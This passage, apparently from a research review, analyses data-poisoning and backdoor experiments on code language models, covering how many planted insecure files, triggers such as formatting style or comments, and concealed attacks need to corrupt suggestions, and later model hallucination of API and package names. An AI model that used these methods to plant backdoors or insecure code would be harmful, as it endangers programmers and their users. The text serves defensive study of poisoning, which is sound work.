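A sparse context is easier to overwrite, but few programmers will ask a model to complete it. To compare the two effects, suppose use is proportional to the number of clean examples, so programmers query the context with 2,000 clean examples 100 times as often as the one with 20. The attacker has 50 planted files for either context, and a and q are as before.

| Clean examples | Relative use | Probability of the target | Added insecure suggestions if the tool samples | Added insecure suggestions if it shows only the likeliest |
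|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 57% | 0.54 | 1 |
| 200 | 10 | 19% | 1.8 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 2.5% | 2.4 | 0 |

The last two columns show how many additional insecure suggestions poisoning causes per unit of use, assuming that the clean examples mostly agree on one option.

If the tool samples completions according to their probabilities, the common context produces more than four times as many added insecure suggestions as the sparse one, because it gets 100 times as many queries, though each is much less likely to produce one. With these numbers, the common context is the better target once it is used more than about 22 times as often as the sparse one.

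If the tool shows only the likeliest completion, the result is reversed. The target has become the likeliest completion in the sparse context, so every query there returns it. In the common context it is still much less likely than the top completion, so the attack doesn't change what programmers see.

Many tools fall between these cases because they sample at a reduced temperature, which makes likely completions even likelier. At a temperature of 0.5, the tool squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If a single token decides between a context's only two options, the added suggestions come to 0.63 in the sparse context and 0.06 in the common one. Even moderate sharpening can therefore cancel the advantage of a popular target.

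Total reach also matters less to an attacker who is after a single company, if that company relies on an obscure library.

### Where counting fails

The formula roughly matches the result for GPT-2 but not for Pythia. With 800 planted examples and one clean example for each of the roughly 56 repositories that selected an AES mode, the formula gives the insecure mode a probability of 91 percent, close to the average of 88.2 percent measured in GPT-2. In Pythia, the same planted files left the probability at 0.0 percent, which the formula could reproduce only with a vastly larger value of a. If a can vary that much between models, the formula predicts very little until someone has measured a.

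The formula also treats each context separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. When Shan and colleagues poisoned a concept with 100 pictures, the attack succeeded 85 percent of the time on the concept itself, 76 percent on its closest neighbours and 22 percent on more distant ones. For unrelated concepts the rate was 5 percent, no higher than a clean model's error rate. Schuster and colleagues saw a milder effect in code, where the poisoned models also became less accurate in other parts of the SSL and AES modules. Planted examples for one library may therefore change the suggestions for similar libraries. Clean examples from similar libraries may also protect one that has few of its own.

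How much protection they give depends on the library, and fixing a at 20 hides this variation. A small library for web requests may follow the conventions of a popular one so closely that the model carries over its habits from the popular library almost unchanged. If a is 2,000 for such a library, an attacker needs 1,820 planted files to overcome only 20 clean examples, nearly as many as for the common context in the worked example. A library with an unusual design would get much less protection. The number of files that import a library is therefore an uncertain guide to how easily an attacker could overwrite the way the model uses it.

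Data without the trigger can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the model had written under an instruction to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list mentioned a user named Michael. After this training, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then repeated the training with 100,000 additional lists, which the model had written for other users without the instruction. This time, the trained model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Their explanation is that the model had at first associated the German influence with the number task, and that the extra lists showed the same task without that influence, leaving the name as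 the distinguishing feature.

Insecure completions are probably less prone to this effect, because planted examples explicitly show the target in the context where the attacker wants it. Another experiment by Clarke and colleagues points in that direction. They put a white patch on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. When they added correctly labelled pictures of those digits without the patch, the share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s that the classifier mistook for a 7 rose from 9.8 to 60.5 percent. The attack almost always worked on patched digits from 0 to 4, which matched the poisoned examples, with or without the extra pictures. Contrasting data could matter more for an attack on a single project. Schuster and colleagues supplied it in their targeted attacks by planting secure files that lacked the project's identifying feature.

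Examples also differ in how much weight they carry. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that when training texts conflict, language models favour formal text with few spelling errors, and more generally text with features that signal agreement with the majority of the data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models tend to prefer correct answers even when their training data contains contradictory ones. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give equal probability to a correct and a corrupted solution that each occurred once. It is unclear whether secure code has a similar advantage, since an insecure option is usually valid code that runs without errors.

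Duplicates distort the counts of both clean and planted files. Programmers copy examples from a library's documentation into many projects, so a hundred clean files may contain little more than one independent example. Filters remove some of these copies before training, and they may remove planted ones too. If a filter reduced 50 similar planted files to one, the probability in the sparse context would fall from 57 to about 5 percent. Training on the same files twice has a smaller effect. If every file counts double while a stays at 20, the probability in the sparse context rises to 63 percent and the one in the common context hardly changes. The actual effect is probably smaller still, because a model is likely to learn less from a file the second time.

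## What poisoning experiments show about rarity

If clean examples protect a trigger context, a fixed number of planted files should work better in contexts with fewer clean files. Aghakhani and colleagues made the closest comparison by running the same attacks on four kinds of Python code and counting how often each kind occurs in public repositories. Their results are consistent with the idea, but the four cases differ in too many ways to confirm it. Experiments on general language models give firmer evidence for a narrower claim, that clean data outside the trigger context offers little protection.

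### Four trials with the same attacks

Aghakhani and colleagues reported three trials in 2023 and added a fourth in the final version of their paper, for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They attacked CodeGen, the model family that Oh and colleagues used in their study of developers, mostly in its smallest size of 350 million parameters. CodeGen is now dated, so the comparison between trials is more useful than the success rates themselves.

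The team collected 614,901 Python files from 18,310 GitHub repositories and divided the repositories into three parts. They used the first part to make planted files and test prompts, the second for clean training files, and the third to check the model's general quality. They then fine-tuned CodeGen on 80,000 files, of which 160, or 0.2 percent, came from the attacker. To make these, they took 20 original files that contained the relevant code, kept them as secure examples, and made seven insecure copies of each, so the 140 insecure examples came from only 20 different programs.

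Each trial concerned a choice between two ordinary-looking pieces of code:

- Path traversal: a web application built with the Flask library sends the user a file whose name the user has supplied. The function `send_from_directory` checks that the file lies in a permitted folder. The target completion, `send_file`, omits the check, so a request for a name that begins with `../` may reach private files.
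- SQL: the target completion inserts the user's input into a database query as text, which allows SQL injection.
- YAML: many programs read their settings from files in the YAML format. The function `safe_load` accepts only simple data, while the target completion uses a loader that lets a malicious file run commands.
- Templates: Flask's `render_template` neutralises any HTML that users submit before it appears on a page. The target completion calls the underlying template engine directly, with that protection off, so an attacker can plant a script that runs in other visitors' browsers.

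The team tested a plain attack modelled on that of Schuster and colleagues, along with two others, Covert and TrojanPuzzle, which hide the insecure code from security scanners.

They scored the attacks by attack@k, the share of test prompts for which at least one of k sampled suggestions contains the target completion. The next table gives the frequencies for each trial and the model's attack@10 before poisoning.

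| Trial | Files with the context in the first part | Estimated clean examples in training | Target completion in all repositories | Attack@10 before poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 88 | 29 | 504 | 12.5% |
| SQL | 249 | 81 | – | 2.5% |
| YAML | 862 | 280 | 87 | 0% |
| Templates | 1,345 | 437 | 7 | 0% |

The estimates in the third column assume that the second part of the collection resembles the first. The first part held 40 percent of the repositories and so roughly 246,000 files. For path traversal, the calculation is:

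88 / 246,000 × 80,000 ≈ 29

The planted examples therefore outnumbered the clean ones by almost five to one in the path-traversal trial, but in the template trial the clean examples outnumbered the planted ones by about three to one. If a model learns little more from seven copies of a file than from one, the attacker effectively had 20 examples, fewer than the number of clean ones in every trial.

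In the final version, path traversal and YAML were the easiest targets and templates the hardest. The first version gives some of the rates in figures. The following table shows attack@10 with 80,000 training files. The path traversal and template rows are for the model after three passes over the data, but the YAML row may be for a different point in training.

| Trial | Plain attack | Covert | TrojanPuzzle |
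|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 50% | 45% | 47.5% |
| YAML | 45% | 40% | 45% |
| Templates | 35% | 0% | 5% |

Each percentage is based on 40 prompts. For the plain attack, the gap between path traversal and templates is six prompts, which could easily be chance. For Covert, the counts are 18 for path traversal and none for templates, a gap too large to plausibly be chance. So the evidence that templates are harder comes mainly from the concealed attacks, even though the plain attack is closer to what happens when someone simply publishes insecure code.

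Attack@10 also doesn't show how an attack's successes are distributed across prompts. In the path-traversal trial, the plain attack produced 123 insecure suggestions out of 400. Only 20 of the 40 prompts received any, with an average of six insecure suggestions out of ten. If every prompt had been equally susceptible, almost all of them would have received at least one. The poisoned model had more or less switched to the insecure function in those 20 programs and kept the secure one in the rest. The code around a library call evidently influences the outcome a great deal, and a count of files that contain the call doesn't measure that influence.

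### Two kinds of rarity at once

Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the poor results for templates to the rarity of the target completion, which they expected to be just as rare in CodeGen's pre-training data. This is plausible, but the template trial also had the most clean examples, so the context could also explain the poor results.

Path traversal had the fewest clean examples and by far the most common target completion. Scaling its 88 files up to the whole collection gives about 220 files with the secure function, compared with 504 occurrences of the insecure one. A model could therefore have seen the insecure function more often than the secure one even without an attack. The corresponding numbers are about 2,155 secure files and 87 insecure occurrences for YAML, and about 3,360 and 7 for templates.

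These ratios exaggerate how likely the model was to suggest the insecure function, because `send_file` also has harmless uses, such as sending a file the programmer has chosen. The unpoisoned model gave the insecure completion for five of the 40 path-traversal prompts. The first version of the paper reported no such cases in any of its three trials, so this measurement also depends on how the team ran the test. Still, path traversal combined a sparse context with a comparatively high prior, while templates combined a common context with a very low prior, so these two trials alone cannot show which difference mattered.

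Comparing YAML with SQL does not separate the two explanations. YAML had about three and a half times as many clean examples as SQL but was the easier target, so the number of clean examples can't be the only factor. The measured prior does not explain the result either. The unpoisoned model produced the insecure SQL code for one prompt and the insecure YAML code for none, a difference that is too small to be meaningful and would in any case make SQL slightly easier.

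The form of the code may have affected the results. A model can copy the insecure YAML call nearly word for word because it looks almost the same in every program, but must adapt an insecure SQL query to the tables and columns of the particular database. This is a guess, since the team did not compare completions of different complexity, and many explanations can fit the results of four trials.

The trials also provide less evidence about obscure libraries than their range of frequencies suggests, because none of the four involved a library that was itself unfamiliar. Flask and the Python library for YAML are both widely used. The path-traversal trial involved a seldom-used Flask function, but a model can learn a good deal about that function from other Flask code.

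The method almost rules out testing rare contexts, because Aghakhani and colleagues took both their planted files and their test prompts from real projects. The path-traversal trial needed 20 files for planting and 40 for prompts, out of 88 available. A context one-tenth as common would have left about nine. When reviewers asked for a trial on improper input validation, the team replied that they could not find real code with a suitable context. They added that an attacker could write synthetic examples instead. Real attackers are therefore less constrained by scarcity than researchers who insist on realistic test data.

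### Adding more clean files

Keeping the planted files fixed while enlarging the training set tests dilution more directly. Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the set to 160,000 files. Averaged over the four trials, attack@10 for the plain attack fell from 41.88 to 36.25 percent. With 40 prompts per trial, that is a drop from 67 to 58 of 160 prompts, small enough to be chance. In the path-traversal trial, they also tripled the original set to 240,000 files and found no significant difference.

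The researchers had expected this result because large language models are known to memorise rare items in their training data. At least between 0.1 and 0.2 percent, the result contradicts the idea that an attack's success depends on the planted files' share of the whole training set. If that share were decisive, halving it should have had a clearer effect.

The share of planted examples within the trigger context may matter, not only the absolute number of planted files. In the path-traversal trial, doubling the training set raised the estimated number of clean examples from 29 to 57, and tripling it raised the number to 86, still fewer than the 140 insecure files. An attack that depended on the share would therefore also have remained effective, though it might have weakened somewhat, so the results roughly fit both explanations.

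The YAML and template trials are more informative here, because clean examples were already in the majority and doubling the training set increased that majority. This is not visible in averages over all four trials, but the first version of the paper gives some separate figures. The next table shows how many of 400 suggestions were insecure with 80,000 training files and with 160,000.

| Trial | Estimated clean examples | Plain attack | Covert | TrojanPuzzle |
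|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal, after three passes | 29 → 57 | 123 → 116 | 90 → 124 | 86 → 116 |
| YAML, after two passes | 280 → 561 | 70 → 53 | 71 → 28 | 91 → 91 |

For YAML, insecure suggestions fell by about a quarter under the plain attack and by more than half under Covert. For path traversal, the plain attack's results barely changed and both concealed attacks became more effective. This pattern would make sense if clean examples begin to matter once they outnumber the planted ones.

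The decline of 17 suggestions in the YAML trial is weak evidence of an effect, for two reasons. First, two other comparisons showed no change. TrojanPuzzle produced exactly 91 insecure suggestions in both YAML runs, and the plain attack in the template trial succeeded on 14 of the 40 prompts both times, even though the estimated number of clean examples rose from 437 to 875. Second, the path-traversal trial showed increases of around 30 suggestions with no obvious cause, which suggests that results can vary by well over 17 from one training run to the next.

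Before fine-tuning, CodeGen had also trained on a large collection of public code in six languages, including Python, which presumably included all of these functions. The estimates therefore describe the competition between clean and poisoned files during fine-tuning and leave out any protection that remained from pre-training. In the image experiments of Shan and colleagues, pre-training protected a concept much less than its volume would suggest, but nobody measured this protection in the CodeGen experiments.

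A larger model was no better protected. After two passes in the path-traversal trial, attack@10 for the plain attack was 40 percent on the smaller CodeGen model and 55 percent on the one with 2.7 billion parameters. Covert rose from 30 to 47.5 percent and TrojanPuzzle from 27.5 to 40 percent. The trial does not establish whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security in *Chasing Shadows* and found that generalizing from one model to another without support was a common error. In their view, researchers generally cannot extend a claim to other model sizes or families without testing it there.

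### A trigger that clean text hardly contains

Souly and colleagues tested dilution on a much larger scale. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power. For the two smallest models, they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

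Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers tested this by comparing the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the model's output with and without the trigger. They judged that an increase of 50 already meant the output had visibly collapsed.

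With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The attack therefore required between 100 and 250 poisoned documents in all these models, and that number did not grow with the training set.

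In another experiment, Souly and colleagues had a more specific goal, getting the model to switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained language model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the proportion of poisoned samples from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples switched about equally often, regardless of the proportion.

What this means for rare and common APIs depends on whether the clean data contained the trigger. In the pre-training experiments the trigger was an artificial phrase, which ordinary text presumably contains rarely if ever. A further experiment, on fine-tuning, makes the point explicit. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed the request. The training data had three components:

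- poisoned samples, with a harmful request, the trigger and a harmful answer;
- an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal;
- between 1,000 and 100,000 harmless instructions with ordinary answers.

The number of poisoned samples again determined whether the attack succeeded, and using a hundred times as many harmless instructions made little difference. But none of the clean samples paired a refusal with a harmful request containing the trigger, which is what a clean example of the trigger context would have been.

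These experiments therefore tested a context with practically no clean examples. They strongly support one part of the argument about rarity, because enormous amounts of text from outside the context did almost nothing to prevent the attack. They don't establish the other part, that clean examples inside the context protect it. The results also don't mean that 250 files are enough to change how a model uses numpy, since honest programmers have published huge numbers of files in which normal code follows a numpy call.

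The attack failed with 100 documents even though it had almost no competition within its context. Targeting an obscure library may therefore reduce the number of planted files an attacker needs only down to some minimum, which depends on how much repetition the model needs to learn the new behaviour at all. That minimum could well be lower for code, because an insecure library call is a plausible continuation, whereas random tokens are very unlike normal output, and because the 140 planted files in the CodeGen trials were copies of only 20.

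Clean data from outside the context had some effect. When Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching models for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text, the attack slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had distributed the poisoned samples, but they could not explain the pattern from the few cases they had. A model may therefore forget planted examples from early in a long training run. It may also forget the few clean examples of an obscure library, so forgetting does not obviously favour the attacker or the defender.

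### Formatting style as the trigger

Tran and colleagues attacked more recent code models. Their main target was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that they describe as the best open model for generating code as of May 2025. They also attacked versions of Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 with 70 and 14 billion parameters, and an older model with 7 billion.

The trigger was the code's formatting. Many Python programmers use a tool that automatically rearranges spaces and line breaks to fit a fixed style. The team used one such tool, Yapf, to format the code in their insecure training samples. An attacker who knows that a company uses Yapf does not have to insert a trigger into its programmers' code, because the code already has Yapf's formatting.

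Tran and colleagues trained one poisoned model for each of five types of weakness, each on 13,638 to 32,706 samples, half of them poisoned. The next table shows the share of real programs in which CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known weaknesses, found the model's completion vulnerable. The first three result columns cover programs that used libraries relevant to the weakness, and the last covers a random selection of programs.

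| Weakness | Original model, Yapf style | Poisoned model, Yapf style | Poisoned model, other formatting | Poisoned model, random programs in Yapf style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 3.4% | 90.9% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal | 3.5% | 64.8% | 5.4% | 29.8% |
| System command injection | 0.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.3% | 95.2% | 9.5% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection | 4.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

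The attack was effective and mostly confined to the trigger style. It worked best with Yapf, the most distinctive of the five styles the team tried. With cross-site scripting, which was also the weakness in the template trial on CodeGen, 83.2 percent of completions were vulnerable even in randomly chosen programs. The model had apparently linked that weakness to the formatting far more than to any particular library. The library mattered much more with SQL injection.

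These results don't show what an attacker could achieve by publishing files. The attacker in this scenario controls the fine-tuning, and only someone with that control could reach a poison rate of 50 percent. Yapf style is also not rare in public code, so poisoned Yapf-formatted files planted in a public corpus would have to outweigh the effect of a great many clean ones.

A preliminary experiment by Tran and colleagues hints at how such competition might turn out. They combined their poisoned set with more than 100,000 ordinary programs from a public collection, split equally among five formatting styles, and trained the model on everything at once. The attack largely failed, and the model behaved much like the original. They blamed the imbalance between the two kinds of data, so they trained on the ordinary programs first and the poisoned set afterwards.

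About 20,000 of the ordinary programs, roughly a fifth, must have been in the trigger style. There were between about 6,800 and 16,400 poisoned samples, depending on the weakness. Clean examples of the trigger outnumbered planted ones in every case, and the attack failed until the team trained on the two sets at different times. Of the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to testing clean examples against planted ones with the same trigger, and it supports the view that clean examples protect against poisoning.

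This evidence is still weak. The combined set contained another 80,000 programs in other styles, and the team did not test whether those alone would have suppressed the attack. Most of the ordinary programs were also unrelated to the weakness, so they were clean examples of the formatting but not necessarily of the library call. The same clean examples offered little protection when training was split into two stages and the poisoned data came last.

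### A rare feature next to a common API

An attacker might try to target a popular library and still get the benefits of a rare context by combining the library call with an unusual feature, such as a particular comment or an import from an obscure framework. Schuster and colleagues did this with the features of a single project.

A combination that is rare in the data is a sparse context for the model only if the model learns to distinguish it from the common call. If the model ignores the unusual feature, it treats the planted files as ordinary examples of the common call, and all the clean files containing that call counteract them.

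Aghakhani and colleagues tested this in the first version of the CodeGen study. They put a harmless-looking comment into their insecure planted files and left it out of the secure ones. The results above come from prompts to which they had added the comment, but they also tested the same prompts without it. The next table gives the number of insecure suggestions out of 400, first with the comment and then without.

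| Trial | Plain attack | Covert | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal, after three passes | 123 / 71 | 90 / 34 | 86 / 3 |
| YAML, after one pass | 46 / 47 | 54 / 41 | 61 / 5 |

In the YAML trial, the plain attack made the model suggest the insecure loader somewhat more often whether or not the trigger comment was present, even though every insecure file contained the comment and hundreds of secure files lacked it. In the path-traversal trial, the comment had some effect, but the model still gave 71 insecure suggestions without it. TrojanPuzzle was much more selective because it needs a word from the trigger to form the insecure code, so the model could hardly produce that code without the comment.

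This agrees with the earlier results on GPT-2, where poisoning aimed at one project also affected many others. Tran and colleagues got a much cleaner separation, but they used thousands of contrasting samples and a trigger that runs through the entire file. When they tried a fixed phrase as the trigger, it led to vulnerable code in 51.1 percent of cases for path traversal in real programs, compared with 64.8 percent for formatting. They think a style is easier to detect because it appears throughout the program.

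A rare feature is therefore an uncertain advantage for an attacker who can only publish files. If the feature is faint, the model may not learn to separate the planted files from the clean ones. The attacker then has to outweigh the clean examples of a popular API, and the insecure suggestion also starts to appear in code without the feature, where more people can notice it. A strong feature should be easier for a model to learn. For example, code might call a popular encryption library from within an obscure web framework whose functions appear on every other line. None of these experiments used a trigger like that.

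### Varying only the frequency

None of the experiments described above changes how often an API occurs while keeping everything else the same. The CodeGen trials compare functions that also differ in their insecure alternatives. Souly and colleagues vary the amount of clean text, but practically none of it contains the trigger. Tran and colleagues add clean examples of the trigger along with much other data.

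A controlled test would compare the same library at different frequencies. Researchers could take a popular library with tens of thousands of files in a public corpus and rename it and its functions everywhere in the training data, so that the model couldn't learn the library's normal use from documentation or forum posts. For each version of the corpus, they would keep the number of library files needed for that frequency and replace the rest with unrelated code. They would have to train the model from scratch, since a pre-trained one might recognise the library despite its new name.

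This approach also solves the shortage of test material that limited the path-traversal trial. Hundreds of the files removed from the training data can serve as prompts, because they are real programs that the model was not trained on.

Four versions of the corpus are enough to distinguish the main explanations. The last three columns of the next table show how well the attack should work compared with the first version if its success depends on the number of planted files, their share within the trigger context, or their share of the whole corpus.

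| Files in the corpus | Clean examples | Planted examples | Number decides | Share within the context decides | Share of the corpus decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 50 | – | – | – |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 50 | same | weaker | same |
| 10 million | 20 | 50 | same | same | weaker |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 5,000 | stronger | same | stronger |

The second row is the only one missing from the existing experiments. The claim that rarely used APIs are easier to corrupt depends on that row's result, because the two rows differ only in the number of clean examples.

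An attack may need both a minimum number of planted files and enough of them to outweigh the clean ones. A fifth version with 4 clean and 10 planted examples would test this, because it has the same ratio as the first version, which has 20 and 50. If the attack fails in the fifth version but succeeds in the first, the ratio is not all that matters.

For each frequency of clean examples, the researchers should also train a model without planted files and record how often it suggests the insecure option, to measure the completion's prior. They could then repeat the attacks with two names for that option, one that programmers know from other libraries, like `verify=False`, and one that occurs nowhere else. In the CodeGen trials, the common context happened to have the unfamiliar completion. Testing both names at every frequency would separate the effect of the completion's prior from the effect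 of the context's frequency.

Clean examples of a popular library may also protect a rare library of similar design. To test this, the researchers could run the sparse versions twice, once with the popular library in the corpus and once without it. If the examples are protective, the attack should be noticeably harder when the popular library is included.

Forty prompts per condition would be too few. At a success rate of 50 percent, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points with 40 prompts and about 5 with 400. Each condition also needs several training runs, because adding prompts does not average out differences between runs. Those differences may explain some of the odd jumps in the CodeGen results. The planted files should be different programs instead of copies, and their positions in the training order should be random. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more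 poisoned samples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of samples that a model processes before its parameters are adjusted.

Researchers should record the probability of the insecure option at the point where the programmer has to choose, as Schuster and colleagues did, in addition to attack@10. With attack@10 alone, a change from 1 to 5 percent in that probability would look like a large success, because ten independent samples at 5 percent include at least one insecure suggestion 40 percent of the time.

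The experiment would need a moderate amount of compute by current standards. The smallest models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 600 million parameters, nearly twice as many as the CodeGen model used in most of the trials. One corpus could contain several renamed libraries, each at a different frequency, provided they are dissimilar enough not to influence one another. Swapping the libraries' frequencies between runs would keep any one library's peculiarities from deciding the result. The same corpora could also test a common API combined with a rare feature. Researchers would leave the library at its full frequency, plant examples only in files that import an obscure framework, and vary the number of unpoisoned files that use both the library and the framework.

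## Why models invent API and package names

A model may invent names for a library that has few clean examples in its training data, even if nobody has planted poisoned files. When a programmer asks for code that uses the library, the model still has to write some function or package name. It was trained to continue code plausibly, so it tends to write the kind of name that similar libraries use. If that name is wrong, the code calls a function or imports a package that does not exist.

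Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, give an example from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They gave CodeGemma-7B, a code model from Google, a short program that ended with a comment and the beginning of a function call. The model completed it roughly like this:

```python
# Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment
response = client.get_latest_upgrade_details(...)   # does not exist
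# The real function: get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress
```

The invented name is the start of the comment with underscores in place of spaces. Building names this way often works. For the comment "Add a user to an IAM group", the right function in Amazon's library is `add_user_to_group`. A model that has seen many such pairs learns to turn comments into names, but it has no list of real functions to check the result against.

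### How two real names became a third

Models can make up package names in a similar way. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, written by Eriksen for the security company Aikido, traces one such name, `react-codeshift`, to its origin. Codemods are small programs that rewrite old code to suit a new version of a library. The npm package `jscodeshift` runs codemods of any kind, and `react-codemod` contains codemods for React, a library for building web pages. In October 2025, someone added 47 instruction files that a language model had written for coding agents to a public GitHub repository. At least two of the files included instructions to run `react-codeshift`, which did not exist.

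Nobody recorded the model's probabilities, but it is easy to see how it could have arrived at the name:

1. The instructions are about updating React code, and many packages for React have names that start with `react-`.
2. Both real tools have `code` in their names, so this is a likely next piece.
3. After `react-code`, the ending `mod` would give the real package. The ending `shift` is also plausible, because `jscodeshift` does the same kind of work.
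4. Once the wrong name is in the text, the model continues in keeping with it. The command went on to give the path of a file inside the imaginary package, in the same layout that real codemods use.

Eriksen registered the name in January 2026 and published an empty package under it, so an attacker can no longer take it. By then, 237 repositories mentioned it. All of them trace back to the original files, mostly as direct copies, so the number measures how far one mistake spread, not how often models make it. If the copies end up in a training corpus, they could teach future models to associate React upgrades with a false name, much as planted examples would, although a filter for near-duplicates should remove most of them.

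Wrong names can also come from the training data. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or an informal name, which a model may then put into an installation command. A model may also apply a naming convention too widely. On npm, an organisation can reserve a prefix for its own packages. The web framework Ember uses `@ember/` for modules such as `@ember/service`, which come with its main package. All five models Churilov tested treated modules with this prefix as separate packages.

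Missing knowledge may not be the only reason models invent package names. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a request to Llama-3.1-8B for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, a European weather forecasting centre. The answer mixed real packages with invented ones. They conclude that the model knows some suitable packages but can't reliably tell them from plausible inventions.

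A model that can name two suitable packages may still invent others when it writes a longer list. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that, in most test configurations, prompts that produced more package names also produced a higher share of invented ones.

### Frequent and rare functions

Jain and colleagues built a test called CloudAPIBench to measure how much a function's frequency matters. It has 622 short Python tasks, each of which stops just before a call to a function in the libraries for the cloud services AWS and Azure. To estimate how often a model would have seen each function, the team counted the calls and definitions with that function's name in the files in The Stack v2 that concern AWS or Azure. They put functions with up to 10 occurrences in the low band, those with 11 to 100 in the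 medium band and the rest in the high band. The paper's percentages imply 267 low-band tasks, 150 medium-band tasks and 205 high-band tasks.

A completion counted as valid if it called a suitable function with arguments that the function accepts. The test does not check argument values, so a call with an insecure setting would pass. The next table gives the share of valid calls for six of the twelve models, all from 2024 or earlier.

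| Model | High band | Medium band | Low band |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.0% | 22.7% | 5.2% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.8% | 52.7% | 12.4% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| Granite-Code-20B | 87.8% | 69.3% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |

Even the smallest of these models was right about four times out of five with frequent functions, but the best model still failed in more than 60 percent of the tasks with rare ones. Larger models mostly did better, and gained far more on rare functions than on frequent ones. The training data of GPT-4o is not public, so the frequency bands are only an approximation for that model. StarCoder2 was trained on The Stack v2, and its results show the same steep decline.

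The decline may not be due to frequency alone, because Jain and colleagues compared different functions. They included both simple and complicated calls in each band, judged by the number of required arguments, but functions also differ in how easy their names are to guess. `send_dtmf_tones` is in the low band, yet a model can almost copy it from the comment "Send DTMF tones to the current call". The name of the Azure function that CodeGemma missed is much harder to guess. If rare functions tend to have less predictable names, this accounts for part of the decline. Many rare functions are also new, and some may have appeared only after a model's training data was collected.

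*Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a preliminary study at Huawei of four models from the CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder families. On average, the models hallucinated 12.75 percent of their calls to outside libraries, compared with 85.25 percent for functions from one of Huawei's internal projects. Public training data presumably contains no examples of the internal functions. The study used only 100 calls of each kind, and these models are also old.

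In CloudAPIBench, most errors with rare functions were calls to invented functions. GPT-4o's percentages correspond to 164 invalid calls in the low band: 87 to functions that do not exist, 55 to the right function with unsuitable arguments, and 22 to a real function that does something else. The other large models also made more than half of their errors by inventing a function. A call to a nonexistent function normally stops the program with an error, but a call to the wrong real function may run without one.

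### When documentation helps

Jain and colleagues then gave the models documentation. Each model first attempted the call, and a search tool used that attempt to find documentation for a similar function. The team added this documentation to the prompt, and the model tried again. If the tool always found the right function, a short list of its arguments raised StarCoder2-3B's share of valid calls from 42 to 87 percent across all bands. A description in words without the arguments raised it only to 53 percent.

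Real search tools make mistakes, so the team also tested one set to find the right documentation only half of the time. The next table compares the results of always adding documentation with those of adding it only when the first attempt looked doubtful.

| Model and band | No documentation | Always added | Added only if doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B, high | 88.8% | 69.8% | 88.8% |
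| StarCoder2-15B, low | 24.7% | 49.4% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o, high | 93.7% | 54.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o, low | 38.6% | 47.9% | 55.4% |

Adding documentation helped models call rare functions, even though it was often the wrong documentation. It lowered success rates for common functions, especially for GPT-4o, which fell from 93.7 to 54.6 percent. When documentation was always added, GPT-4o succeeded about half the time in every frequency band. The search tool also found the right documentation about half the time, so GPT-4o apparently followed whatever it was given, even for functions it had called correctly without help.

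The team considered an attempt doubtful if it named a function that does not exist or if the model had given any part of the name a probability below 0.8. This worked because the models generally assigned lower probabilities when they were wrong. The model's probabilities therefore contain some of the information needed to recognise a guess, but a user who sees only the finished code cannot see them.

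### Packages invented in response to ordinary requests

An attacker can do little with an invented function, because only a library's maintainers can add functions to it. An invented package is more dangerous, since anyone can usually register the name. Models produce invented packages in two ways. In a natural hallucination, the user describes a task and the model invents the name itself. In an induced hallucination, the user's request already contains something false and the model goes along with it.

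Churilov measured natural hallucination in five models in April 2026, reusing 39,969 programming questions from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), a large earlier survey. About half the questions came from Stack Overflow and a language model wrote the rest. They were split equally between Python and JavaScript. Churilov extracted the package names from nearly 200,000 answers and checked doubtful ones against the live registries. The next table gives the hallucination rates as a share of all package mentions and of all answers.

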